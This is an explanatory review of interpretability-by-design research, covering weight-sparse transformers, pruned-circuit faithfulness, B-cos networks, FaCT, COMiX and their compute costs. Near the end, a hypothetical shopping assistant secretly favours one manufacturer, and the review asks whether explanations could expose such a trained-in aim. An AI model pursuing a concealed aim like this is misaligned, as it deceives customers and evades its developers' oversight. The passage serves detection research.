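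Gao and colleagues describe the circuit that tracks whether a variable called "current" is a set or a string as only partially interpretable. One attention head copies the variable's name to the place where the code assigns its value. When the name appears again later, another head uses it to find that place and copies back the type. The parts involved have 100 edges to the rest of the model.

### A prediction about long lists

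The circuit for closing lists determines whether a list needs one closing bracket or two. The model's embedding for an opening bracket activates three channels, which an attention head combines into a single bracket signal. The head gives almost equal weight to every token, so its output is the average of this signal over all the text so far. A second head makes two closing brackets more likely if the average is above a threshold. This mechanism led to a prediction that the researchers could test on the whole model.

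The average is a poor measure of nesting, because it depends on the length of the text. Suppose every opening bracket counts as 1, every other token counts as 0, and the threshold is 0.15:

| Text so far | Opening brackets | Tokens | Average | Predicted ending |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short flat list | 1 | 10 | 0.10 | One bracket |
| Short nested list | 2 | 10 | 0.20 | Two brackets |
| Long nested list | 2 | 40 | 0.05 | One bracket (wrong) |

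The threshold and the counts are invented, but the real model failed on long nested lists, as expected from the circuit. The failure appeared in the full model, before pruning, and varied with the strength of the averaged signal. The researchers also caused the opposite mistake by putting unmatched opening brackets in a comment before a flat list. This raised the average, and the model closed the list with two brackets.

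Dense models of similar ability also failed on long lists, so a circuit in a sparse model can suggest where to look for faults in a dense one. This does not show that the dense models also average over brackets, because they could fail on long lists for other reasons.

This circuit also shows how much a simple diagram can leave out. Its six main channels have 283 edges to the rest of the model. The researchers omitted another 59 attention channels and neurons, with 1,217 edges, and rescaled other nodes to compensate for some of these omissions. They checked one omitted layer that seemed to repeat an earlier layer's signal. Replacing its output with a multiple of that signal, plus a constant, did about a sixth as much damage as removing the output, so the layer was mostly redundant. They warn that careless rescaling can hide superposition.

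### Bridges to ordinary models

Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as dense models of comparable ability, so developers will not replace their main models with them. Gao and colleagues therefore tried to use a sparse model to explain an existing dense one. They trained the sparse model alongside a set of bridges, which translate activations between the two models before every attention and MLP layer. Each bridge has an encoder that turns dense activations into sparse ones and a decoder that does the reverse.

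Good translation at each point would not guarantee that the two models compute in similar ways. The training therefore also runs hybrids, in which one model processes the text up to a certain layer and the other runs the remaining layers. It penalises any difference between the hybrid's predictions and the dense model's. Each hybrid switches models only once, because with many layers there are far too many ways to mix the two.

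To test the bridges, the researchers changed a readable channel in the sparse model and translated the change into the dense one. Suppose the channel is 3 for a double quotation mark and −2 for a single one, and the decoder multiplies this value by (0.1, −0.2, 0) to get its contribution to three dense channels. Switching from double to single then adds −5 · (0.1, −0.2, 0) = (−0.5, 1, 0) to the dense model's activations, which should make it treat a double mark as a single one.

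The first test applied this approach to a four-layer dense model given a string that opened with a double quotation mark. As the researchers strengthened the change, the model's probability of closing the string with a single quotation mark rose steeply. In the second test, the code ended in "return True", which should be followed by a new line. The researchers changed a channel that is strongly negative on lines beginning with words such as "if" or "while", which end in a colon. This made the dense model more likely to produce a colon, though the effect was weaker than in the first test.

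Both results show that a readable channel in the sparse model can point to a direction in the dense model that influences that model's behaviour, but not that the rest of the sparse circuit has a dense counterpart. The researchers chose both channels by hand and describe the work as preliminary. They suggest training bridged models on narrow but important kinds of text, such as examples of deception or refusal, which would need less computing power than explaining everything a large model does.

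### What Gao and colleagues could not settle

Many nodes still serve several functions, especially in circuits for harder tasks, and some concepts remain spread over several nodes. Gao and colleagues suggest that much wider models might solve this, but also think a little superposition may always be useful to a network. Some nodes carry information in how strongly they activate as well as in whether they do, so an explanation has to account for both. For example, the bracket average differs between code outside a list, in a flat list and in a nested list.

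Mean ablation is an imperfect test of whether a circuit reflects the model. Causal scrubbing is a stricter test, which requires that swapping two activations that supposedly mean the same thing makes no difference, and that giving a supposedly irrelevant node values from random training examples does no harm. The circuits do not fully meet these conditions. In early experiments, the second condition alone was much harder to satisfy than mean ablation, because random values disturb the model in ways that a fixed average does not.

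The researchers still preferred mean ablation to activation patching, another common method, which replaces a node's value with its value from the paired example. In one version of the variable task, both examples in a pair use the same variable name, so patching leaves the information about the name in place and misses the part of the circuit that copies it.

These results concern small models and tasks with two possible answers. When Gao and colleagues announced the work, the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo asked how it could extend to larger circuits, such as those behind a model's high-level goals. In the paper, Gao and colleagues expect complex behaviours to produce very large circuits that people may need automated tools to understand, and they accept that some behaviours may have no simple description.

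### Circuits that the model does not use

*Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful* (Drori, 2026), a project from Anthropic's fellowship programme, repeated the main experiment using two-layer models trained on simple stories, with three language tasks in place of Python. On two tasks, all the sparse models had smaller circuits than the dense one. On the third, telling questions from statements, only two sparse models did, and by a smaller margin. The paper then tested whether the pruned circuits reflect what the original model does.

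Drori's first test used a nonsense rule that a model would not learn from ordinary text. After a sentence such as "when leo went to the woods", the correct next word was "is", and after the same kind of sentence about a girl, it was "when". Pruning still found a circuit of about 30 nodes that gave the correct word a probability of about 95%. The normal version of the task, with "he" and "she", needed about ten nodes. The real behaviour thus took fewer nodes, but pruning could also create behaviour that the model did not have.

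Some circuits for real tasks left out essential steps. In the original model, one attention head attended from the end of the sentence to the person's name. In the pruned model, the head attended equally to every token. It still worked because the remaining values were close to zero except at names, so the average over the sentence carried only information about the name. A reader of the circuit would conclude that the model doesn't need to locate the name, although the original model does.

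Pruning also changed what individual nodes responded to. One node responded to male names in the original model, but after pruning it responded to female names with the opposite sign. Another detected questions in the pruned model but did not distinguish them from statements in the original. Labels for these nodes based on the pruned model's activations would therefore be wrong for the original.

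The last test used sentences such as "when leo went to the shop, mia urged him", where the pronoun refers to the first person. Drori pruned the model using only sentences with one male and one female name. A circuit can solve these by matching the first name's gender or by choosing the opposite of the second name's gender. The two rules give different answers when both names have the same gender. The original model got 81% of those sentences right, so it must mostly have used the first name. Drori ran the pruning 100 times, changing only the random starting point, and 77 runs reached the required loss. Many of those 77 produced a circuit that gave the right pronoun almost no probability when the genders matched, so different runs could produce contradictory explanations of the same model.

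Drori traces part of the problem to normalisation. Removing most nodes makes the activations smaller, and the final normalisation then scales up what is left. A few nodes that had little influence in the original model can therefore determine the answer in the pruned one. Holding the normalisation at its original strength made circuits much larger. It also made them behave more like the original on same-gender sentences in one model, but less so in a smaller one, so it isn't a complete remedy.

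One important difference from OpenAI's tests is that Drori set deleted nodes to zero instead of to their averages, because this usually gave smaller circuits. Drori later considered that averages might have been more faithful, but with averages, a circuit for choosing "he" or "she" took about 100 nodes. One commenter, who had generally found that averages gave smaller circuits, was surprised by the difference but called the examples of nodes changing their behaviour very clear.

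Another commenter had seen similar problems when pruning other kinds of circuits, and attributed them to nodes that cancel each other out. Suppose two nodes add 3 and −3 to a logit. Pruning can delete both without changing the logit, even though deleting either one alone would change it by 3. The commenter proposed a tougher test, in which an adversary tries to make the circuit fail by restoring any selection of the deleted nodes. A faithful circuit should keep working. In the example, restoring only one of the two nodes would shift the logit by 3, revealing that pruning had removed nodes that matter. The adversary has to make the same selection for a whole batch of examples, because otherwise it could break faithful circuits by exploiting random noise.

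Drori criticizes the pruning method, not sparse training itself. The criticism most directly affects the 16-fold difference, which depends entirely on what pruning finds. Sparse models might still have much smaller circuits under a stricter method, but Drori left testing this to future work. The explanation of how OpenAI's model closes lists has better support, because it correctly predicted mistakes that the unpruned model made on text unlike the examples used for pruning.

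Other ways of finding circuits can mislead too. Researchers use cross-layer transcoders to draw graphs of how an already trained model reached an answer. Drori expected these graphs to be more faithful than pruned circuits, but wanted someone to check. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* examines a toy model whose true circuit is known. The transcoders could replace a multi-step calculation in that model with a sum of one-step calculations that gave the same answers.

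### Explaining one weight at a time

Researchers can avoid pruning by examining what each weight does. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, set one nonzero weight to zero, ran the model on a collection of text and recorded where its predictions changed most. They gave these passages to Google's Gemini 3 Flash, which wrote up to 100 short Python functions to describe when the weight matters. For instance, a function might return true whenever the current token is "import" or "from".

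To test a function, they removed the weight everywhere except where the function was true, and then everywhere except where it was false. Suppose the model's normal loss is 2.3400 and removing the weight raises it to 2.3410:

weight active only where the function is true: loss 2.3401, so 90% of the effect returns

weight active only where the function is false: loss 2.3409, so 10% of the effect returns

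The function passes if the first figure is at least 75% and the second is at most 25%. It must also be false for at least half of the tokens, which rules out descriptions that cover nearly every token.

The table shows the percentage of sampled nonzero weights for which a function passed. The strict test averages results over ten new sets of text and requires them to be reliably good.

| Model | Same text | New text | Strict test |
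|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's sparse model (Python code) | 37.3 | 35.3 | 15.0 |
| Drori's sparse model (stories) | 21.4 | 17.2 | 9.6 |
| Drori's dense model (stories) | 13.2 | 9.0 | 1.5 |
| Pythia-70m, a dense model (general text) | 12.0 | 5.0 | 0.4 |

The two story models are the best comparison because they were trained on the same text, and the sparse model's rate is about six times as high. The paper's abstract gives the share of interpretable weights in sparse models as 12 to 31%, which doesn't match any of these columns. By the strict test, at least 85% of the nonzero weights in each sparse model have no reliable description. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim also say that most of a sparse model's parameters can be explained, but that count includes the weights that are zero, which have no effect.

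Weights with a larger effect on the loss were easier to describe, and about a quarter of the high-impact weights in the sparse models passed the strict test. Pass rates varied by up to 30 percentage points depending on which language model wrote the functions, but the ranking of the four models stayed the same.

The method can reveal more detail than a neuron's label. One neuron in OpenAI's model responds to numbers, and some of its nine input weights matter for single-digit numbers, others for numbers with two or three digits. The functions describe when a weight matters, but not what it contributes to the calculation. They mostly concern one token and its immediate neighbours, and none tracked a condition such as being inside an open string.

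### Sparse connections without sparse training

Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction*, look for sparse connections in a dense model that somebody has already trained. They approximate a weight matrix W as the product of two matrices that consist mostly of zeros:

W ≈ A · B

The product creates a set of intermediate units, each of which reads from a few inputs through A and writes to a few outputs through B. A unit with ten inputs and ten outputs has 20 nonzero weights but contributes to 100 entries of W, so sparse matrices can reproduce a dense one. The method divides a fixed number of nonzero weights between A and B and adjusts the two matrices in turn to match W's output on a small sample of text. Another version matches W itself and needs no text, but it may use some of its limited weights on inputs that rarely occur.

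To extract a circuit, Yan and colleagues rank the units by their estimated effect on a task, keep the highest-ranked ones and fix the others at their average values. They tested this on GPT-2 and several of Alibaba's Qwen models, the largest with 27 billion parameters, using tasks that included choosing pronouns and identifying indirect objects. They compared methods only when the altered models had nearly the same loss before pruning. Their circuits typically matched the performance of transcoder circuits with fewer connections, and fitting the matrices took less than 1% as much data as training the transcoders.

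This makes it possible to study much larger models than sparse training allows. But most of the experiments replaced only one MLP matrix, so the resulting circuits describe one step of a computation that otherwise stays dense. The researchers also replaced all 48 attention and MLP matrices in GPT-2 small, but the approximation errors accumulated and the remaining weights needed further training. As with bridges, the circuit belongs to a replacement that only approximates the original model.

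It may be possible to explain some behaviours without a new set of units. Arora, Wu and colleagues report in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that the MLP neurons of ordinary language models can describe a computation as sparsely as the concepts from sparse autoencoders. If so, a few neurons may be enough to explain a behaviour even in a dense model, although each still has far more connections than a neuron in OpenAI's sparse models. The commenter who warned about cancelling nodes suspected that recent research on circuits of ordinary neurons has the same problem, but had not checked.

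## How far inside the model does each kind of explanation reach?

In language models, B-cos explanations attribute the output to the input words, SoLU makes some neurons interpretable, and weight sparsity lets researchers follow the steps from input to output. B-cos explanations reach further in image models, where researchers have traced a prediction to units inside the network, and those units to pixels.

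### One sentence, three explanations

Wang and colleagues tested B-cos on the indirect object task, in which a language model reads, for example, "Anna and Tom found a key. Tom gave the key to" and has to choose between "Anna" and "Tom".

A B-cos model scores how much each earlier word contributes to predicting "Anna" rather than "Tom". In the converted GPT-2 and Llama models, the correct name almost always ranked first, so "Anna" would probably get the highest score.

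This score leaves open which rule the model used. It may have chosen the first name in the text, the name that appears only once, or the name of the person who is not giving anything away. All three rules end with the model copying "Anna", so all three could produce the same high score. The repeated "Tom" may matter only because it changes the attention weights, which B-cos scores take as given. A developer could tell the rules apart by changing the text:

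| Text | First name | Name that appears once | Person who is not giving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anna and Tom found a key. Tom gave the key to | Anna | Anna | Anna |
| Tom and Anna found a key. Tom gave the key to | Tom | Anna | Anna |
| Anna and Tom found a key. Anna smiled. Tom gave the key to | Anna | no answer | Anna |

In a SoLU model, the reader would get descriptions of neurons. Elhage and colleagues found neurons that respond to particular words and contexts, so it is reasonable to expect some that respond to names or to verbs of giving, though nobody has shown this for the name task. Such neurons would still not explain the most important step, where an attention layer must carry "Anna" to the end of the text, because SoLU changes only the MLP layers.

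A weight-sparse model could show the rule itself. One attention head might mark the second "Tom" as a repetition, and another might use that mark to copy the other name. Someone who found this circuit could predict that the model would do worse once "Anna smiled" was added. But this circuit is extrapolated from the ones Gao and colleagues found for Python code. The closest evidence from weight-sparse models is Drori's work on pronouns, where different pruning runs produced contradictory rules for the same model. Yan and colleagues extracted circuits for the name task, but from ordinary models.

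The three kinds of explanation also differ in how many texts they apply to. B-cos scores describe one prediction, whereas a neuron's label is meant to cover every text that activates the neuron, and a circuit is meant to cover every text of a certain kind. The broader explanations are more useful if true, but one example cannot confirm them.

### Tracing a prediction through inner neurons

Every neuron in a B-cos network has its own row, so Böhle and colleagues can trace its activation back to the pixels just as they trace a logit. The same approach works from the neuron to the output, so a developer can divide a logit among a layer's neurons and then each neuron's share among the pixels.

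The earlier network with three neurons shows how the parts fit together for the input (3, 4):

| | From the first input number | From the second input number | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Through the first neuron | 1.03 | 0 | 1.03 |
| Through the second neuron | 1.38 | 2.45 | 3.82 |
| Output | 2.41 | 2.45 | 4.86 |

The bottom row is the usual B-cos explanation. The rows above it add that most of the output passed through the second neuron.

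This is only informative if people can tell what the neuron represents. They can for the watermark neurons that Böhle and colleagues found, but later measurements suggest those neurons are not typical. Alignment pressure makes the path from a neuron back to the pixels easier to read, but it does not ensure that the neuron responds to the same thing in every image.

### FaCT and its shared concepts

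In *FaCT*, Parchami-Araghi, Rao and colleagues (2025) replaced single neurons with concepts from a sparse autoencoder, which Anthropic had used to find concepts in language models. They inserted the autoencoder after one layer of B-cos networks already trained on ImageNet, leaving the networks' weights unchanged. The autoencoder describes the layer's activations at each position in the image with a few concepts, usually 16 or 32, chosen from 8,192 or 16,384.

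Researchers normally use an autoencoder only to study a model from outside. In FaCT, the remaining layers receive the autoencoder's approximate description in place of the original activations. The approximation thus becomes part of the model, and nothing that the description leaves out can affect the prediction. Parchami-Araghi and colleagues also removed the autoencoder's biases so that two sums hold exactly:

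logit = sum of the concepts' contributions

concept activation = sum of the pixels' contributions

In one example, a concept for the colour yellow contributes 4.3% of the logit for "school bus". A developer with autoencoders at two depths can also trace one concept to another. For example, an early concept for curves contributes 2.9% of the activation of a later concept for wheels. As with other B-cos contributions, these percentages may differ from the effect of removing a concept.

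ImageNet accuracy fell by less than 3% in all the versions the researchers selected. To check whether each concept responds to similar things in different images, they used DINOv2, an image model from Meta whose internal features tend to be similar for similar objects. They averaged these features over the pixels that activated a concept, compared the averages between images, and subtracted the result for randomly chosen regions, so a score of 0 means a concept is no more consistent than chance. In the last block of a ResNet-50, the B-cos network's own channels scored 0.09 on average and the FaCT concepts scored 0.37. For an earlier block of a DenseNet-121, the scores were 0.11 and 0.39.

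Parchami-Araghi and colleagues also asked 38 volunteers to rate how clear they found 200 randomly chosen concepts and 60 B-cos channels, each illustrated by the ten images that activated it most. The concepts received much higher ratings than the channels in both early and late layers. For 33 of the 38 volunteers, ratings of late concepts correlated at least moderately with the DINOv2 scores.

The study also tested whether highlighting the pixels responsible for a concept helped. The reported gain was about half a point on the five-point scale for early concepts, but the chart of this comparison includes only concepts that scored 2.5 or less without highlighting. Each group had about four people, so some of those scores were probably low by chance, and a second group would tend to rate the same concepts higher even if highlighting made no difference.

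In a separate test, the researchers removed concepts in order of importance and recorded how fast the logit fell. It fell faster when they ranked concepts by B-cos contribution than when they used either of two post-hoc rankings. One of those, based on Sobol indices, was at a disadvantage because there were so many concepts that the researchers had to use far fewer samples per concept than usual. It still needed more than 32,000 runs of the model for each image.

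In earlier layers, removing just a few concepts made accuracy collapse. These concepts were active in every image, and the researchers suspect that they represent the average activation. If so, they act much like the biases that the design removes. The contributions still sum exactly to each logit, but part of every logit comes from concepts that reveal little about the particular image. The B-cos ranking still did best when the researchers left these concepts in place.

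The most detailed example is a picture of basketball that the model classified as volleyball. The ordinary B-cos maps for the two classes did not explain the confusion. FaCT showed that concepts for balls, jerseys, people in sports shirts and limbs had contributed to both logits, while one other concept contributed only to volleyball and another only to basketball. The shared concepts help explain why both classes scored highly, but a concept that adds the same amount to both logits cannot determine which is higher. To explain the mistake, a developer would need to compare how much each concept contributed to the two logits, and could then remove a concept to see whether the answer changed. Parchami-Araghi and colleagues do not report such a test.

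Some concepts remain unreadable, and nobody knows whether a model without them could perform as well. The researchers expect the method to work for language, since both B-cos layers and sparse autoencoders already do, but they have not tried it.

### COMiX and its training examples

*COMiX* (Sivaprasad, Kangin and colleagues, 2025) explains a prediction by pointing to similar parts of training images. A doctor, for example, might want to know which earlier scans resemble a new one, and in what respect. Mario Fritz, a co-author, was also on the original B-cos team.

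COMiX uses a B-cos network to turn each image into a list of feature values. It then classifies a new image in four steps:

1. It finds the training image with the most similar list and takes that image's label as a provisional answer.
2. It selects the features that are most informative about the provisional class.
3. For each of these features, it finds the training images with the closest values.
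4. It counts the labels of those images and chooses the most common one.

The B-cos rows then show which pixels produced each feature value in the new image and in its matches. In one example, COMiX correctly classified a Bombay cat, a black breed, by matching it with seven images of Bombay cats and one of a boxer dog. The boxer match shows that one of the features does not separate the two animals well.

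The pixel maps do not explain the provisional answer, even though it determines which features the later steps can use. Sivaprasad and colleagues prove that two images with the same explanation must receive the same prediction, but they assume that every matched image has the provisional label, which does not hold for the boxer dog.

COMiX also treats each feature of the network's last layer as one concept. The FaCT measurements suggest this is risky, since ordinary B-cos channels were much less consistent than the autoencoder's concepts. Different objects in two images can produce the same value for a feature.

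On ImageNet, COMiX was 74.3% accurate, compared with 77.8% for the B-cos transformer and 78.9% for a conventional one. It scored five points lower than the B-cos transformer on a dataset of bird species, but slightly higher on CIFAR-100 and a dataset of car models.

The tests of its explanations gave mixed results:

| Test | COMiX | Best other method | Rank of COMiX among seven |
|---|---|---|---|
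| Adding important pixels (higher is better) | 0.737 | 0.495 | 1 |
| Share of cases in which confidence rises (higher is better) | 36.5% | 30.1% | 1 |
| Deleting important pixels (lower is better) | 0.121 | 0.110 | 7 |
| Average drop in confidence (lower is better) | 41.3% | 34.2% | 6 |

Only the first of these results appears in the abstract. The figures for the other methods come from an earlier paper, so the comparison also mixes the effect of the explanation with the effect of the model. Sivaprasad and colleagues suggest that COMiX could help detect manipulated images but have not tested this.

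### What each explanation is good for

B-cos and its extensions are the best fit for checking a single decision because they explain the model's output for that specific input. A moderator can see which words contributed to the decision, and a FaCT user can also see which concepts did. But neither the FaCT study nor the earlier B-cos BERT study tested whether the explanations helped people recognise wrong predictions.

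The same methods can help find spurious cues, which are features that predict the right answer in the training data but are unrelated to the task. Word scores showed the problem with "blacks" in the hate-speech model, and the watermark neurons are another example. Concepts could make the search easier, because a developer can look at all the images that activate a suspicious concept. Parchami-Araghi and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which B-cos attributions helped guide the training of image models. There is less evidence on how many unknown cues a developer would find, or whether post-hoc methods would reveal the same ones.

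Predicting failures requires an explanation that holds for new inputs. The weight-sparse circuit for closing lists is the strongest example, because researchers used it to find errors that the full model made. A B-cos map can only suggest what to test next. SoLU neurons could also suggest tests, but Elhage and colleagues mainly studied whether people could describe the neurons and did not use them to predict mistakes.

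The evidence is weakest for finding hidden aims. Suppose a shopping assistant always favours one manufacturer, whatever the customer asks. A B-cos network without biases assigns the whole logit to the input, so this preference would have no score of its own. The scores might highlight "best" and "phone" in the customer's question, and each explanation would look innocent. A neuron or circuit could in principle reveal the preference, so research on the inside of models seems more promising here. But so far, Gao and colleagues have only proposed using sparse models to study deception. The papers that introduced B-cos, SoLU and weight-sparse transformers did not test whether their explanations could expose an aim deliberately trained into a model.

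### Two literatures with few links

B-cos networks and SoLU both appeared in June 2022, but the research that followed has mostly developed separately. Gao and colleagues discuss SoLU in their paper on weight-sparse transformers but not B-cos. Wang and colleagues cite many papers on attribution and faithfulness but none on SoLU or circuits, even though the name task comes from circuit research. For that task, they cite a dataset that Brian Muhia published on Hugging Face. The references in COMiX are about image models and methods for explaining them.

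FaCT connects the two literatures. It cites the B-cos papers, including the one on language models, along with *Towards Monosemanticity* and an OpenAI paper on sparse autoencoders whose first author is also Gao. The connection is limited to sparse autoencoders. When Parchami-Araghi and colleagues note that a channel may not correspond to one concept, they cite research on image models but not Anthropic's work on superposition. FaCT appeared in October 2025, a month before the weight-sparse transformers paper, so neither had much chance to discuss the other.

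Because of this separation, an obvious experiment has not been done. Someone could extract a circuit for the name task from the B-cos version of GPT-2, then check whether the words that feed the circuit are the ones with the highest B-cos scores. Wang and colleagues have built that model, and Yan and colleagues have extracted circuits for the same task, but neither paper compares the two kinds of explanation. Both groups test explanations by removing parts, and FaCT's test of removing concepts is close to the one in which Gao and colleagues froze a circuit's nodes.

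## What does interpretability by design cost?

The extra computing power needed for interpretability varies widely between designs. Softmax linear units slowed training by less than 1%. B-cos networks usually lose a little accuracy and seem to run somewhat slower. Weight-sparse transformers need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as ordinary models of similar ability.

These figures mix different kinds of trade-offs, including how well the finished model does its job and how much compute it needs. Training uses compute once, but running the model uses more every time somebody uses it. Developers may also be unable to reuse existing models and the software written for them.

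In every row of the table, the researchers who developed or promoted the design also measured its costs. The models differ so much in size and purpose that the table can't be used to rank the designs.

| Design | Measured by, and model size | Task performance | Training compute | Running compute | Reuse of existing weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| B-cos image networks, from scratch | Böhle and colleagues, about 6 to 300 million parameters | 0.2 to 2.0 points less accurate for eleven convolutional networks, up to 10.3 for small transformers | Same number of epochs | Up to about 2% more multiplications (calculated below) | No |
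| B-cos image networks, converted | Arya and colleagues, about 6 to 300 million | 0.2 to 2.8 points less accurate in ten of twelve cases, after equal extra training | 10 to 66 extra epochs to match B-cos from scratch; two networks never did | As above | Yes |
| B-cos BERT | Wang and colleagues, about 110 million | About 1 to 3 points less accurate | Five epochs, as in ordinary fine-tuning | 31% to 89% slower in repeated runs | Yes |
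| B-cos Llama | Wang and colleagues, about 1 billion | Perplexity about 14% higher | 4 million extra sentences | No figure | Yes |
| Softmax linear units | Elhage and colleagues, 10 million to 50 billion | Equal to ordinary models 0.95 to 1.05 times the size | Less than 1% slower | No figure | No |
| Eight active neurons per layer | Korznikov and colleagues, five-layer models | Equal loss | Eight times as many neurons per MLP layer | No figure | No |
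| Bilinear layers | Pearce and colleagues, about 30 million | Equal loss | About the same training time as SwiGLU | No figure | Yes, with slightly higher loss at 1.1 billion |
| Weight-sparse transformers | Gao and colleagues, up to tens of millions of nonzero weights | Comparable ability | 100 to 1,000 times as much | 100 to 1,000 times as much | No, but bridges can link them to an existing model |

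### The extra work in a B-cos layer

A B-cos layer computes the same dot products as an ordinary layer, but it also computes the length of its input, divides the dot products by that length to get the cosines, and rescales the outputs. The weight vectors' lengths add no computation at run time because software can calculate them once after training.

These steps need little arithmetic. A BERT layer that turns 768 numbers into 768 others performs

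768 · 768 = 589,824 multiplications

for its dot products. The B-cos version adds 768 to measure the input, 768 divisions and 768 multiplications to rescale the outputs, or about 0.4% in total. For a small convolutional layer with 64 channels in and out and a 3 × 3 filter, the same count gives about 2%.

Actual running times can rise much more. In the first version of their paper, Wang and colleagues report how long several post-hoc methods took on conventional BERT and on B-cos BERT. These methods spend most of their time running the model repeatedly, so their running times are an indirect measure of its speed. LIME took 31% longer on the B-cos model, and Shapley value sampling took 89% longer. This is probably because a graphics processor finishes the dot products very quickly but then has to go back over the results in memory for each of the small extra steps. Better software could reduce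 the slowdown by combining some of these steps.

B-cos models can also use more memory. Sequential Integrated Gradients, a version of Integrated Gradients that handles one word at a time, needed 69 GB on the B-cos model and 29 GB on the conventional one. This method computes gradients, as training does, so training a B-cos model may also take more memory. LIME and Shapley value sampling, which only run the model forwards, needed only 1 GB more on the B-cos model than on the conventional one.

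### The saving on each explanation

B-cos models recover some of this cost when users ask for explanations. LIME runs the model thousands of times to explain one prediction, whereas a B-cos explanation takes one forward and one backward pass. Wang and colleagues compared the methods on 100 film reviews from IMDB, using one Nvidia H100 processor:

| Method | Model explained | Time (seconds) | Memory (GB) |
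|---|---|---|---|
| B-cos | B-cos BERT | 0.08 | 2.78 |
| DecompX | Conventional BERT | 0.76 | 48.38 |
| LIME | Conventional BERT | 6.82 | 21.96 |
| Shapley value sampling | Conventional BERT | 37.22 | 21.95 |
| Sequential Integrated Gradients | Conventional BERT | 67.46 | 29.09 |

The B-cos explanation was more than nine times as fast as DecompX, the fastest of the post-hoc methods in the comparison, and used about a seventeenth of the memory. (The later version of the paper gives 2.82 GB instead of 2.78.)

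The first of the two versions presents the times as totals for 100 reviews, while the later one presents them as times per example. The later description must be right, because LIME used 3,000 runs per review, and completing the 300,000 runs for 100 reviews in 6.82 seconds would require roughly twice the H100's peak speed for reviews of typical length.

On these figures, LIME takes about 0.7 milliseconds longer per run on B-cos BERT. One B-cos explanation saves 0.68 seconds compared with DecompX, which would offset the slowdown on roughly 1,000 ordinary predictions. B-cos would therefore save time overall for a moderator who wants a reason for every decision, but not for a company that explains one decision in 100,000.

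The comparison leaves out the fastest post-hoc methods. Multiplying the gradient by the input also takes one forward and one backward pass, so B-cos should have little or no speed advantage over it. The reason to prefer B-cos to that method is its better explanations.

Explaining a weight-sparse model takes far more work. Gao and colleagues used 5,120 pruning runs to find circuits for all 20 tasks on one model, and also spent a day on each circuit they studied closely. But a circuit is meant to explain a whole class of texts, so the effort is not directly comparable with that of explaining one film review.

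### Keeping what an existing model has learned

Conversion lets developers reuse most of the work that went into a trained model, but they have to choose between saving compute and gaining accuracy. The average 5.2-fold speedup that Arya and colleagues report applies if training stops once the converted network matches the accuracy of a B-cos network trained from scratch. Their higher accuracy figures come from training for the full 90 epochs, the same as training from scratch.

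For a general model such as CLIP, the loss depends on how people use it. When classes were described in words, the two converted versions, which had different training data, scored 47.2% and 44.7% on everyday images, while the original scored 51.5%. When Arya and colleagues trained a new linear classifier on each model's image features, the better converted version reached 76.7%, close to the original's 77.8%. On specialised images, its best score was 83.3%, compared with the original's 85.5%. The converted network had therefore kept most of the useful information about the images, even though its outputs no longer matched the text network's as well. Developers who can train a small classifier for their own task lose less than those who use CLIP without one.

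Small language classifiers need only modest extra training. One pass through the training data took B-cos BERT 5 to 40 minutes on a single H100, depending on the dataset. For models that write text, Wang and colleagues used 500,000 sentences for GPT-2 and 4 million for Llama. Given the maximum lengths they set, this comes to at most 256 million tokens for GPT-2 and at most about 4.1 billion for Llama.

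A developer would have to repeat the conversion for each new release of the underlying model. Conversion requires access to the model's weights, so customers who use a model only through a company's online service cannot convert it. The experiments started from general pre-trained models, so they do not show whether conversion would preserve what a chatbot learns in later training, such as following instructions or refusing dangerous requests.

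Weight-sparse transformers give up much more. Gao and colleagues trained theirs from scratch on about 35 billion tokens of Python code. Most had a vocabulary of only 2,048 tokens and a context window of at most 256 tokens. Models this limited cannot replace a general assistant, regardless of how much compute they need.

### Why scattered zeros waste a graphics processor

A weight-sparse model with only one nonzero weight in 1,000 can still be slow to run, even though multiplying by zero is unnecessary, because graphics processors are fast only when they work on solid blocks of numbers. To multiply two matrices, an H100 copies a rectangular tile of numbers from its main memory into a small, fast memory on the chip. Specialised circuits called tensor cores then multiply the whole tile.

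A tile can be as large as 128 by 256, which is 32,768 numbers. If one weight in 1,000 is nonzero and these weights are scattered at random, the tile contains about 33 of them. The processor could skip a tile that contained only zeros, but the probability of finding one is

0.999^32,768 ≈ 0.000000000000006

The processor moves and multiplies nearly all the zeros as if they were ordinary weights, so it does about 1,000 multiplications for each one that affects the result.

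The alternative is to fetch the nonzero weights one by one and multiply them on the processor's general-purpose circuits. Gao and colleagues cite speeds of about 989 trillion operations per second for the H100's tensor cores and 60 trillion for its other circuits. At those speeds, this method should be faster once fewer than about 6% of the weights are nonzero. In practice, they report an advantage only when fewer than 1% are nonzero, probably because looking up scattered numbers also takes time.

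Tensor cores can run faster when at least two of every four neighbouring weights are zero. This at most doubles the speed, and the researchers generally got less. Even a doubling would be a small gain for a matrix in which 99.9% of the entries are zero.

During training, a weight at zero may become nonzero again, so the software has to calculate an update for every weight. For a 2,048 by 2,048 matrix, that means about 4.2 million updates, even though only about 4,200 weights stay nonzero. The optimiser, the program that decides the size of each update, also stores two running averages for every weight. When Gao and colleagues tried keeping only the most important averages, the models learned less well. They also found that removing weights gradually helped, but this means training a denser model for much of the run.

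Some of the penalty comes from unfinished engineering. Many neurons stop working during training, and the researchers think their method searches inefficiently for the best connections. They wrote faster software for some of the steps but did not use it in training, because the necessary changes would have slowed their experiments. They consider these problems solvable.

Gao and colleagues do not think better engineering can remove the whole penalty. A chip built for scattered weights would need wiring that could carry any weight to any arithmetic unit, and that wiring would take up space that a conventional chip uses for more arithmetic. They conclude that sparse models cannot match dense ones in efficiency and are unlikely ever to reach the abilities of the most advanced models, because a competitor with the same budget could always train a more capable dense model.

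This argument applies only to scattered zeros. Mixture-of-experts models divide some layers into large dense blocks and use only a few of them for each token, so the processor can skip the rest. Gao and colleagues suggest combining the two kinds of sparsity, which could save computing power and might also reduce superposition.

### Two ways around the penalty

Their first proposal is to build a series of readable models up to the level of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model. Researchers would study these models much as biologists study fruit flies, hoping to find patterns of computation that also occur in frontier models.

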